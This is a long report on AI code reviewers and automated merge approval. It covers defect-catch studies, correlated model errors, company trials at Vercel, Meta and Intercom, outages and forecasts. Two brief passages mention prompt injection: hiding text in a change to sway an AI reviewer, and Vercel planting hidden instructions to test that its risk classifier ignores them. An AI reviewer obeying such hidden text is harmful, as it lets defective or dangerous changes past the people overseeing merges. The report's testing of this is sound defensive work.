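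The rise to 54% means that many more changes get useful comments, but it doesn't measure what share of the defects the system finds. A pull request with one reported bug and three missed ones counts toward the 54%. The other 46% may have been fine or had defects that nobody noticed. The 1% figure counts only findings that an engineer marked as wrong, so it leaves out missed defects and any wrong findings that nobody marked.

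Cloudflare's system reviewed 48,095 proposed changes between March 10 and April 9, 2026. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds, and the average cost was $1.19. It produced 159,103 findings, but a repeat review lists any unfixed problem again, so some of these are probably duplicates.

Engineers at Cloudflare can force an approval by writing "break glass" in a comment. They did this for only 0.6% of changes, which suggests that the AI reviewer seldom blocked something they urgently wanted to merge. But some engineers may have rewritten correct code because that was easier than overriding the reviewer. The override rate also leaves out changes that the reviewer wrongly approved, since those don't need an override. Cloudflare says the system doesn't replace human review. It has trouble assessing a change's effects on other systems and finding faults that depend on timing, like the one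 that sells the last item twice.

### Who can approve and who can block

Anthropic's reviewer only comments, and a person decides whether to approve. GitHub's Copilot reviewer can approve only where an administrator has turned that on; otherwise its reviews are advisory. According to GitHub, administrators can also limit which files Copilot may approve, and a later push cancels its approval. Cloudflare's reviewer can both approve and block. It is set to favor approval, so a change with a single warning still passes.

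An AI reviewer that can block merges needs a low false-alarm rate, or it will hold up good work, while one whose approval replaces a person's needs a low miss rate. A team could therefore sensibly let an AI reviewer block changes long before letting it approve them alone.

The Claude Code team gives its AI reviewer more authority than the product has. Two team members, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, described the arrangement in a July 2026 interview, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). A code owner always manually reviews the most critical changes to the core of Claude Code. An owner must also approve any change to certain areas, including the system prompt, which is the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model. For Claude Code's "outer layers", Claude increasingly does the whole review.

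The team started with human review of everything and dropped it for particular files once the AI reviewer was "catching 100% of the issues there". Wu said this took more than six months. After an incident, the team adds the pull request that caused it to a set of test cases, so that later versions of the reviewer don't miss the same problem.

This is a careful way to build trust, but the 100% can only refer to issues that somebody found. People reading those files could notice what the AI had missed, but once they stop, a missed defect may stay hidden until it causes trouble. A team could keep checking the AI against human reviewers by having people review a random sample of the changes it approves.

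### How many known defects AI reviewers catch

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested AI reviewers on 90 agent-written fixes for Django, a web framework. All 90 fixes had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, but after stronger tests and a recheck of every label, the researchers counted 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. The reviewers could read the code, run it and write their own tests.

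At high effort, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 25 of the 55 wrong fixes and rejected two of the 35 correct ones. In the running example, 80 of the 840 changes that pass the checks are defective. A reviewer with these error rates would approve about 36 of the 80 defective changes and 717 of the 760 sound ones, which lowers the share of defective changes from 9.5% to 4.8%. That is slightly better than the example's human reviewer, who catches half of the defects. The calculation doesn't need to assume that the reviewer and the tests miss defects independently, because every fix in the experiment had already passed tests.

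The effort setting also matters. At low effort, Opus accepted 37 of the wrong fixes, and 18 of its 70 approvals had no recorded reasoning. A pull request marked only "approved" wouldn't show that difference.

The 25 misses may overstate the problem. For 32 of the 55 wrong fixes, the bug report may not have required the behavior that the failing test checked, so it could have been reasonable to accept some of them. The sample is also small, and two of the three researchers work for a company that makes a similar review tool.

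For *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) took bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, traced the corrected lines to the earlier pull request that had last edited them, and asked AI reviewers to examine that pull request. The best systems found about a third of the 174 known defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found only 8.1%, even though 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged it only by how useful its comments were could badly overestimate how well it finds defects.

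A third is low for a final check, but these were hard cases. If the traced pull requests did introduce the defects, every defect had already got past the project's tests and any review. The best two systems also found nearly half of the high-severity defects. They ran on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, so newer models may do better.

AI reviewers do far better on short programs. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), six models judged small Python and Java programs against written requirements and accepted only about 1% of the buggy ones. The table compares the three studies.

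| Reviewer | What it reviewed | Defects missed | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, Farrag | Short programs | about 1% | 4–6% |
| Opus 5.5, high effort, Shen and colleagues | Fixes that passed their tests | 45% | 6% |
| Haiku 5.5, high effort, Shen and colleagues | Same fixes | 51% | 11% |
| Best systems, Pereira and colleagues | Pull requests traced from later bug fixes | about 67% | not measured |
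| Gemini Code Assist, Pereira and colleagues | Same pull requests | 92% | not measured |

Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of defects. Farrag's buggy programs generally fail ordinary tests, while Shen and colleagues deliberately chose wrong code that passes them. A second check at a merge gate has to catch code that passes, because the tests have already stopped the obvious failures. The short programs also came with their full requirements, which pull requests often lack.

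False-alarm rates depend heavily on who labeled the code. Farrag's reviewers rejected some programs that the benchmark called correct, and closer inspection found real defects in 79 programs that had passed an earlier audit of the labels. The table gives the corrected rate of 4–6%.

### Programs written separately that failed together

Researchers have long known that people working separately can still make the same mistakes. N-version programming aims to make software more reliable: several teams write the same program, and the system runs every version and takes the majority's answer. It works best when the versions fail independently, so that two rarely go wrong on the same input.

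Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, without discussing it with one another. After each program had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and they rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. A few types of fault, mostly in the geometry, caused most of the shared failures.

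The result applied to one program, and some supporters of N-version programming disputed it. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI, using the same specification with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those made no errors on the million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. In the most common mistake, the program drew a circle through three points when it needed the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

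Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a majority vote of three programs failed on 131. But one program failed on 10,469 inputs, which raised the average. Without it, the average was about 173, so much of the apparent gain came from outvoting that program.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 12 models and 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, the figure was only 24%. Programs were also more likely to fail together on edge cases, such as values at the limits of a problem, than on ordinary inputs. The $50 order is one such edge case. If many models would write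 `total > 50`, a reviewer running on one of them may well judge it correct.

### How often models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors across more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, the grader marked a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer itself, which made weaker models look better than they were.

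Adding more models may therefore help less than a team expects. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if they were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

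People may make more varied mistakes than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If code review is similar, a moderately good human reviewer could add more to an AI review than a second AI would. But none of these tasks was code review, so the figures don't show how large the effect is there.

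### A fresh context, a different model or new evidence

The simplest way to make an AI reviewer more independent is to start it without the conversation that produced the code. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rated their own code changes as more correct than identical changes attributed to other models. A fresh session removes the reminder that the model wrote the code, but it may not help much with finding mistakes. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written, and found no significant difference between reviews in the same session and reviews in a new one.

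A model's preference for its own code may be a preference for a certain style. *Style, Not Self* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while two other models, judging the same pairs, chose Haiku's about 64% of the time. The difference disappeared after the researchers removed surface features such as documentation. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) reports little or no self-preference in a task where software could verify each correction. For a merge gate, a model's trust in any well-documented code is then a greater concern than bias toward its own work.

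Changing the model seems to help more, although it is hard to tell whether that is because the models differ or only because the new reviewer is more skilled. In Song's experiment, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. A cheaper model from a different company did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

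In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review and rewrite each other's solutions to 116 programming problems without running the code.

| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

More than two-thirds of the improvement in GPT-5.5's programs came from a second look by GPT-5.5 itself. When it reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed 3 and broke 13. A reviewer that only approves or blocks changes can't break working code this way, but a coding agent that automatically applies every review comment could.

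Repeating a review may add almost nothing. Shen and colleagues had Opus 5.5 review 20 of the Django fixes a second time at high effort, and none of its verdicts changed.

A reviewer can get new evidence by running the code. Farrag cites an experiment in which five of six AI reviewers rejected fewer acceptable changes after seeing official test results, and another in which telling reviewers that all the tests had passed made no significant difference. In a merge pipeline, the tests have usually passed already, so the useful step is to run something new, such as a $50 order, and compare the result with the shop's offer. Opus could run code and still accepted 25 wrong fixes, so having that ability doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will make this kind of check.

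Running code can also introduce errors into the review. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), Jin and Chen describe a filter for false alarms. When a reviewer rejects a program and proposes a fix, the filter runs both versions. If both pass the tests and give the same results on extra inputs, it overrules the rejection. If the extra inputs left out a $50 order, the filter would overrule a reviewer who correctly rejected the shipping function, because the wrong and corrected versions differ only for $50 orders. Farrag also found that the filter's released code never called the tests from one of the benchmarks, so those tests couldn't fail.

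Giving reviewers different sources may help more than using different models. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites an experiment in which models that voted on the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals, compared with 22.9% when they had independent sources. For the web shop, one reviewer could work out the right charges from the published shipping offer before seeing the code.

### The argument for ending mandatory human review

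*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, June 2026) argues that coding agents make human review unnecessary for most changes. It gives three reasons. First, agents can serve every purpose of review, including finding defects, enforcing style and spreading knowledge. Second, having people review code written by agents is unworkable, because people end up approving plausible code they can't examine properly, and the queue grows as agents write faster. Third, review takes 10–15% of developers' time at large organizations, and it still takes as long even though agents leave fewer defects for people to find.

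Monperrus proposes that an independent agent approve most changes. People would still decide on high-risk changes, new designs, and regulated code where the law requires a named person to be responsible.

The case against relying on human review is fairly good. Bacchelli and Bird found that few review comments concern defects, and reviewers in Yu and colleagues' data approved more agent changes over time while commenting less. The evidence that agents review code better is weaker. It rests partly on their progress in fixing bugs, from solving under 2% of SWE-bench problems to over 70% of a checked subset in about two years. But those scores count every fix that passes the tests, including the wrong ones a reviewer is supposed to catch.

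Pereira and colleagues conclude the opposite, that AI reviewers should assist people and not control merges, because the best ones find only a third of known defects. That result doesn't settle the matter either, since the original projects' own checks and reviews presumably missed all of those defects. A fair test, which none of these studies ran, would give people and AI reviewers the same set of changes, all of which passed their tests but some of which are defective, and the same information about what each change should do.

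Monperrus answers the objection that a model may miss defects by proposing that several different models must all approve a change before it is merged. If three reviewers each miss half of the 80 defective changes, 10 get past all three when the misses are independent, and 40 when the reviewers all miss the same ones. The agent experiment that Monperrus published with Ron and Baudry in the same month suggests that the real benefit lies somewhere between these extremes. Requiring agreement also blocks more sound changes. If each reviewer independently rejects 5% of the 760 sound changes, three reviewers block about 108 of them, up from 38 with one.

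The plan also has agents call in a person when they are unsure. This helps with doubtful cases but not when the reviewer is confidently wrong. Monperrus also concedes that someone can hide text in a change to try to influence an AI reviewer, and that no defense fully prevents this.

Monperrus says judgments about design and ethics belong in design documents, requirements and separate reviews, because people reading individual diffs rarely make them well. That may be true, but somebody still has to notice when a change departs from an earlier decision. If an agent adds a loyalty discount after the shop's owners have decided to drop discounts, an AI reviewer could catch the conflict only if it can see that decision.

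In practice, Monperrus's plan is close to what the Claude Code team already does. Both depend on sorting changes correctly, because a dangerous change that looks routine would never reach a person.

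## What happened to unreviewed changes after merge

If people read only the risky changes, the team has to sort its changes correctly and find out how the unread ones behave after they merge. The web-hosting company Vercel tried this on its largest repository, and *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes the trial's design and results.

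### How Vercel sorted its changes

The repository holds Vercel's marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages, dashboards and internal tools, and gets over 400 pull requests a week. A person used to have to approve every one. Changes took an average of 29 hours to merge once they were ready for review, though reviewers approved 18% of them in under five minutes.

Vercel had Google's Gemini model read each change's title, description and diff and label the change high or low risk. High risk covers logins, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure. Low risk covers styling, documentation, tests, refactoring and features that are switched off. The model has to quote lines from the diff, then give its reasoning, then choose a label, so that the label is based on the code rather than the title. If the model finds no evidence of risk, it labels the change low risk.

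Two fixed rules override the model. A change to 100 or more files always counts as high risk, and a change to code with designated owners always needs a person's approval. An assessment costs about five cents.

The trial had three phases:

1. The classifier labeled every pull request, but the labels had no effect. The team spent about three weeks adjusting the prompt until the labels were accurate enough.
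2. Vercel's agent posted each label and the reasons for it on the pull request, and engineers could report mistakes.
3. The agent approved low-risk changes, which satisfied the merge gate. High-risk changes still needed a person, and engineers could ask for a review of anything.

Vercel decided in advance to stop if reverts exceeded 5.1% of changes (three times the usual 1.7%), if rollbacks exceeded 7.2 a week, or if the engineers turned against the system. None of these happened. Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that merged without review and two of the 513 low-risk changes that somebody reviewed. Rollbacks fell from 2.8 to 1.9 a week, and Vercel traced none of them to a change that the agent approved.

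The average time to merge fell to 10.9 hours. Reviewers reached large high-risk changes after 9.0 hours instead of 24.7, and their rate of flagging security concerns on high-risk changes rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. The increase in flagged concerns may be the most valuable result, if the concerns were sound. The share of high-risk changes that reviewers rubber-stamped fell only from 12.4% to 11.9%.

One rollback during the trial involved an incident after a change to how the site redirects visitors. The classifier had correctly labeled the change high risk, but a person reviewed it and mistakenly approved it. This is only one case, and nobody counted the incidents that reviewers prevented.

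### How much 671 merges can prove

None of the 671 merges was reverted, but the true revert rate could be above zero. Vercel puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval at 0.6%. If 58% of 400 weekly changes merge without review, that interval allows for anywhere from no reverts to slightly more than one a week.

Both reverts among the 1,184 low-risk changes were in the reviewed group, but this doesn't show that unreviewed changes did better. If the two reverts had fallen at random, both would have landed in the reviewed group about 19% of the time.

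The reviewed and unreviewed changes may not have been alike, because Vercel didn't assign changes to the two groups at random. Engineers chose to have 43% of the low-risk changes reviewed, and they may have picked the ones they were least sure about. In 70% of those voluntary reviews, the reviewer left no comment, so the trial partly compares changes merged without approval with changes approved without comment. Random assignment would make the groups comparable, but Vercel would need roughly 5,800 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the revert rate from 0.4% to 0.8%. That is about ten times as many changes in total as it had.

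The trial provides no evidence about skipping review for payments or logins, because those changes weren't supposed to qualify. Some may have qualified anyway, since the classifier labeled only 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes as high risk. A person might never see the other 7% to 8% unless the code had a designated owner. Counting test changes as low risk is also questionable, because a weakened test makes every later pass less informative. Meta's RADAR system, by contrast, does not merge changes from any runbook with "test" in its name.

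The revert count also includes only faults that somebody noticed and chose to undo. If the web shop's shipping function had been among the 671 changes, customers with $50 orders would have paid $5 too much, and the revert count would have stayed at zero until someone complained. Even then, an engineer might have fixed the condition in a new change instead of reverting the old one.

Vercel sells the agent that approved the changes, so it had a reason to publish a good result, but it set its stopping rules in advance, which makes the result more credible. The trial is fairly good evidence that a team can stop requiring review of styling and documentation changes without causing frequent, visible breakage, but much weaker evidence that unreviewed changes contain no more defects than reviewed ones.

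### Low revert rates and easy changes

Other companies report similar records. Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, reports 500 AI-approved changes at the messaging company Customer.io with no production incidents. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes a pilot of just over 100 AI-approved changes with no reverts. By the calculation Vercel used, the true incident rate at Customer.io could be as high as 0.8%, and the true revert rate at Intercom could be almost 4%.

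Adams and colleagues report that Meta's RADAR system had merged 331,720 changes, and that the changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of Meta's other changes. But RADAR is meant to pick safe changes, so its rates should be lower whether or not its review is effective.

Meta's risk score shows how large this selection effect can be. If flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents, an unflagged change is about a fourteenth as likely to cause an incident as a flagged one. That gap would appear even if Meta reviewed both groups in the same way. Choosing only the safest changes could widen it much further.

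Two other findings at Meta are more informative. When Meta relaxed RADAR's risk threshold to let the safest half of changes qualify instead of the safest quarter, it saw no sign of worse outcomes. Its experts also examined the incidents and judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. Company staff made that judgment in hindsight, but it addresses whether review would have helped, which the ratios don't measure.

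In RADAR, changes from automated tools wait for a set time before merging, and a reviewer can reject them during the delay. Some human-written changes merge first and are reviewed afterward.

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, lets AI approve about 19% of its pull requests with no human reviewer. It reports reverting 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones. On the frontend, it reverted 0.22% and 2.00%. These rates compare changes by who wrote them, so they don't measure the effect of AI approval. Even as a comparison of authors, they may mislead, because agents drive over 93% of Intercom's pull requests and the few that people still write by hand may be unusually hard. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* raises a similar objection, that if the easy changes go to automation, human revert rates will rise even when people work as well as before.

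Intercom's downtime from breaking code changes fell 35% while deployments doubled, so downtime per deployment fell by about two-thirds. This drop is harder to explain by selection, because the figure covers every kind of change. But Intercom was changing much else at the time, including how it builds its software, so AI approval may have contributed little to the drop.

### More changes and more incidents at Honeycomb

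Results were worse at Honeycomb, which sells tools for monitoring software. Merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026, and by June AI had helped write at least 82.6% of new lines of code. Incidents rose from about 18.5 a quarter in 2024 to 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second.

Honeycomb says the number of merged changes grew about 2.5 times. If each change were as likely to cause an incident as before, that would mean about 46 incidents a quarter. The first quarter had far fewer and the second had somewhat more, so the incident rate per change may not have changed much. Engineers still had almost three times as many incidents to handle in the second quarter, which Honeycomb says put a real strain on its teams.

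Honeycomb doesn't let AI approve anything, so none of this came from dropping human approval. A team that keeps its reviewers can still have many more incidents if it merges many more changes. Honeycomb had no spectacular failures, such as a deleted database, and credits safeguards that limit the damage from any one fault. It also reorganized and hired during the period, so it can't isolate the effect of AI.

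### Agent and human changes after they merged

Public repositories allow larger comparisons, but between agents and people rather than between unreviewed and reviewed changes. Three studies use AIDev, the public collection of agent pull requests that Duma and colleagues drew their review rates from.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 37,623 pull requests, 33,596 from five agents and 4,027 from people, and followed the merged ones for 90 days. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for later pull requests that fixed a merged one within 30 days. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) used the static-analysis tool SonarQube to check Python projects before and after 1,210 merged agent bug fixes and find the problems each fix introduced.

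| Author | Reverted within 90 days (Kraishan) | Fixed within 30 days (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) | Bug fixes that added a static-analysis issue (Cynthia and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 5.5% | 13.2% |
| Devin | 14.5% | 3.7% | 26.0% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 3.5% | 20.8% |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 5.2% | 22.5% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 3.2% | 53.3% (8 of 15) |
| People | 11.5% | – | – |

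Which agent looks best depends on the measure. Codex had the lowest revert rate but the highest rate of later fixes, while Devin had the highest revert rate but a fairly low fix rate.

Kraishan identified reverts by searching for later commits to a pull request's most-changed file whose messages looked like reverts. Such a commit may have undone a different change to that file, which could help explain why the human revert rate is so much higher than Vercel's usual 1.7%. The low Codex rate may partly reflect the projects sampled, because many of the 17,756 Codex pull requests came from projects with no human pull requests in the sample.

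Takerngsaksiri and colleagues show that matching bug fixes to earlier merges by shared files can overcount faulty merges. Within 30 days, 22.9% of agent merges had a later bug fix that touched one of the same files, but only 4.5% had a fix for a fault in the merged change itself. To identify those fixes, the researchers labeled a sample of the merge-fix pairs by hand, had an AI model judge the rest, and checked some of its verdicts.

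Over the same period, developers or agents later fixed 3.68% of agent merges and 2.34% of human ones. Within the same repositories, the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for agent changes, with a 95% range of 1.10 to 2.39. This comparison is probably fairer than comparing revert rates, but people may still have given agents different kinds of tasks.

In the same repository, a pull request with ten times as many commits as another had about six times the odds of a later fix after merging. This fits the earlier argument about retries, although a commit isn't the same as a failed attempt. A team could treat a high number of commits as one more reason to have a person review a change.

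Kraishan searched added lines for patterns that can signal security flaws, such as passwords written into the code, and found at least one in 2.9% of agent pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its pull requests were far larger than the others'. The search can flag code that is secure, and it misses flaws that depend on context. Kraishan also found that no agent's changes needed more follow-up commits per changed line than human changes did.

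Cynthia and colleagues found new issues in 190 of the 1,210 bug fixes, or about 16%. Most concerned maintainability, such as duplicated text or overly complex functions. Only 48 of the 1,190 issues were bugs, but SonarQube gave 41 of those its highest severity. The most common was a call to a function with the wrong number of arguments, which can crash a Python program. A static-analysis check before the merge would catch many of these with little effort. The study had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show that agents add more issues than people do.

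The pull requests in all three studies date from December 2024 to July 2025. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the percentages are a poor guide to how agents perform in late 2026.

### Outages with a published cause

An outage is evidence about automated merging only if someone establishes that an automatically merged change caused it. In *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related*, Allen (2026) linked several large outages in November 2026 to companies that cut staff and relied on AI to write code. The causes that operators and officials have given don't support such a simple link.

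On November 12, a fault in Microsoft's network gateway servers disrupted Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft 365 services. Microsoft (2026) traced it to a hidden defect that a July update had introduced into a Windows configuration these servers used. Three ordinary conditions then coincided: maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. The servers stopped responding, and their traffic moved to others, which also failed.

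The update had passed its load tests. According to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026), the tests focused on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, while the fault was worse on machines with more. *Bug Behind Microsoft Outage Lurked Undetected in Data Centres Since July* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) adds that the simulated traffic didn't match real conditions. The tests missed the fault because of their inputs, as the two shipping tests did.

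Microsoft insisted that AI didn't cause the outage, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. The company has an interest in saying so, but a person could easily have made the mistake described in the published explanation without AI.

Other outages had even less to do with AI-written code. The day after Microsoft's outage, the US aviation regulator halted flights nationwide. Hanna and Muldowney report in *Why is Everything Breaking?* that officials eventually blamed newly installed fiber optic cable. In October 2025, a race condition in automated network management disrupted Amazon's cloud service. Hall (2026) notes in *AI code quality* that the published cause was a defect in the automation, not AI-written code.

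AI had an indirect role in some of the November outages. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a US senator's office linking outages at banks and the National Security Agency to botched security patches. AI models had been finding vulnerabilities faster than before, and technical teams were rushing to fix them. A security specialist told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test every update fully. If that account is right, there were more urgent changes than teams could fully test, which could happen whether people or AI wrote the patches.

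*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey in which 81% of 300 senior engineering leaders said their organization had had an incident linked to AI coding tools in the past six months. This is weak evidence because Undo, which ran the survey, sells debugging tools, the leaders decided for themselves what counted as "linked", and the figure has no comparison with incidents from other code.

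Even an accurate count could be misleading. Suppose a company has 20 incidents in six months, a tenth of its changes are AI-assisted, and those changes are no riskier than the rest. The chance that at least one incident involves AI-assisted code is about 88%. So a figure near 81% could appear even if AI had no effect on reliability.

### What a gradual release can find

A team can collect in production some of the evidence it no longer collects before the merge. In a gradual release, the team gives the new version to a small share of users and compares its error rates, speed and sales with those of the old version. The team then expands the release or, if the new version fails, rolls it back before most users see it.

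Giving a new version to a small share of customers first works best for faults that are frequent, visible and reversible. If a web shop gets 10,000 orders a day and gives each new version to 1% of its customers for one day, the new version handles about 100 orders.

| Fault in the new version | When the shop would probably find it |
|---|---|
| Every checkout crashes | Within minutes |
| One order in 1,000 crashes | About a 10% chance of even one crash on the first day |
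| Orders of exactly $50 pay $5 too much | When a customer complains, if anyone does |
| The server slowly runs out of memory over two weeks | After the full release |
| The login page has a security hole | When somebody looks for it, possibly an attacker |

A longer trial would help with the second fault but not with the third, because a sale with the wrong shipping charge looks like a normal one. The shop would need more specific monitoring, for instance comparing each shipping charge with a separate calculation based on the published offer. That calculation is another oracle, and it helps only if its author understood the offer.

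Microsoft's July update shows that a fault can surface late despite gradual release. The update ran worldwide for more than three months before the conditions that triggered the fault coincided. By then, engineers couldn't reverse it quickly by the usual methods and had to write a new update. Fast rollback therefore protects less against old faults than against new ones.

The timing of follow-up fixes also suggests that watching a change briefly after merge isn't enough. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came after the first week. At Intercom, a change reaches production 12 minutes after merge on average, and the engineer who ships it is expected to watch it. That is sensible, but an engineer who watches for an hour would see few of the faults that take longer to appear.

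Production also tests the whole system, not just its code. Intercom says most of its largest outages came from infrastructure, unexpected customer behavior or other companies' failures. Better checks on code changes would have done little to prevent those outages.

### Measuring what the gate misses

Counts of reverts and incidents include only the faults that people find by accident. To estimate what share of faults its checks miss, a team has to deliberately search merged changes for faults, or plant some and see whether the checks catch them.

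A random audit of merged changes can also give an estimate of the miss rate. In the running example, the earlier audit found 19 defects in 200 changes, which implies that about 80 of the 840 passing changes are defective. The checks stopped another 120 defective changes, so the gate missed about 80 of 200, or 40%. Given sampling error, the miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 50%.

If the auditors find only 80% of the defects, about 100 defective changes merged and the miss rate is closer to 45%. The team can estimate what share of defects the auditors miss by having a second person independently examine some of the same changes, though two people may overlook the same defects.

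Estimating the rate of rare defects requires larger samples. If an audit of n changes finds no defects, the true defect rate is probably below about 3/n. To support a claim that fewer than 1% of unreviewed changes are defective, a team would have to audit about 300 changes and find no defects. At half an hour each, that takes 150 hours. Supporting a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 audits and 1,500 hours, so few teams could do it for every type of change.

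To measure the miss rate more directly, the team plants known faults in copies of real changes and sends the copies through the same tests, AI review and risk classifier, with the final merge switched off. If 40 of 100 planted faults get through, the estimated miss rate is again 40%, with a range of about 31% to 50%. Narrowing the range to five points either way would take about 370 faults.

The result applies only to faults like the ones the team planted. Almost any gate would catch crashes and missing functions. A better set would include past incidents, wrong boundary values and misread requirements, in roughly the proportions that audits find. Vercel runs a similar, smaller test for one kind of risk before each deployment. It hides instructions to the classifier inside a change in three different ways, and the classifier must not follow any of them.

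A team with limited time could test with planted faults whenever it changes the agent, the tests or the AI reviewer, and audit a few random merges every week. The audits should include changes that the classifier labeled low risk, because nobody else will read those.

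## Forecasts for agent-written code in production

Most merge records from 2025 and 2026 involve agents that stronger models have since replaced. A team writing merge rules for 2027 has to guess how agents and the volume of their changes will develop. Published forecasts cover the share of code that agents write, the number of changes that merge, whether people still review them, and how good the code is. Even if agents write nearly all code, as some forecasters expect, it could break more or less often than code does now.

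### The share of code that agents write

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Anthropic sells coding agents, so Amodei had a stake in people believing this. The forecast was also far above the share of code AI was writing at Anthropic around that time. According to the company's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of its merged code before Claude Code came out in February 2025.

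Amodei's 90% forecast came due in September 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks it as missed, which seems right for software in general. Cawley's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (November 2026) reported that nearly all teams ship AI-written code, a much weaker claim than saying AI writes nearly all of their code. Intelligibberish complains in a skeptical scorecard, *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), that Amodei's prediction "quietly became 'at Anthropic'" after the deadline passed.

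Even the narrower version of the forecast probably came true late. In the 2025 conference talk *Engineering at AI Speed*, Wolff described how the Claude Code team used its own agents to ship 90% of its production code, but that was one team. Across the company, Claude wrote more than 80% of merged lines in May 2026, eight months after the deadline. Anthropic's leaders give a figure of 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% is probably a little low, because the company can't trace every line and some of the untraced lines came from other automatic tools. So Amodei was wrong about software in general and roughly right about Anthropic, though the date he gave was several months too early.

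Once agents write most code, a further rise in their share has little effect on how much a passing check proves. Suppose 9.5% of people's passing changes and 10.3% of agents' are defective, the rates for two of the illustrative authors earlier. If agents' share of passing changes rises from 80% to 100%, the overall defect rate rises only from 10.1% to 10.3%.

### How such forecasts have erred

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, expected much slower progress than occurred. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Only company leaders tended to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd suggests reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months. Extending Amodei's outer deadline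 in the same way moves it to September 2026, which fits Anthropic's figures reasonably well.

Only one of the five forecasts that AI Forecast Ledger has settled came true, which seems to conflict with Todd's conclusion. The ledger records "the loudest public predictions", which are often the boldest, while Todd relied heavily on surveys and forecasting panels. Typical forecasters could easily have expected too little even though the loudest ones expected too much.

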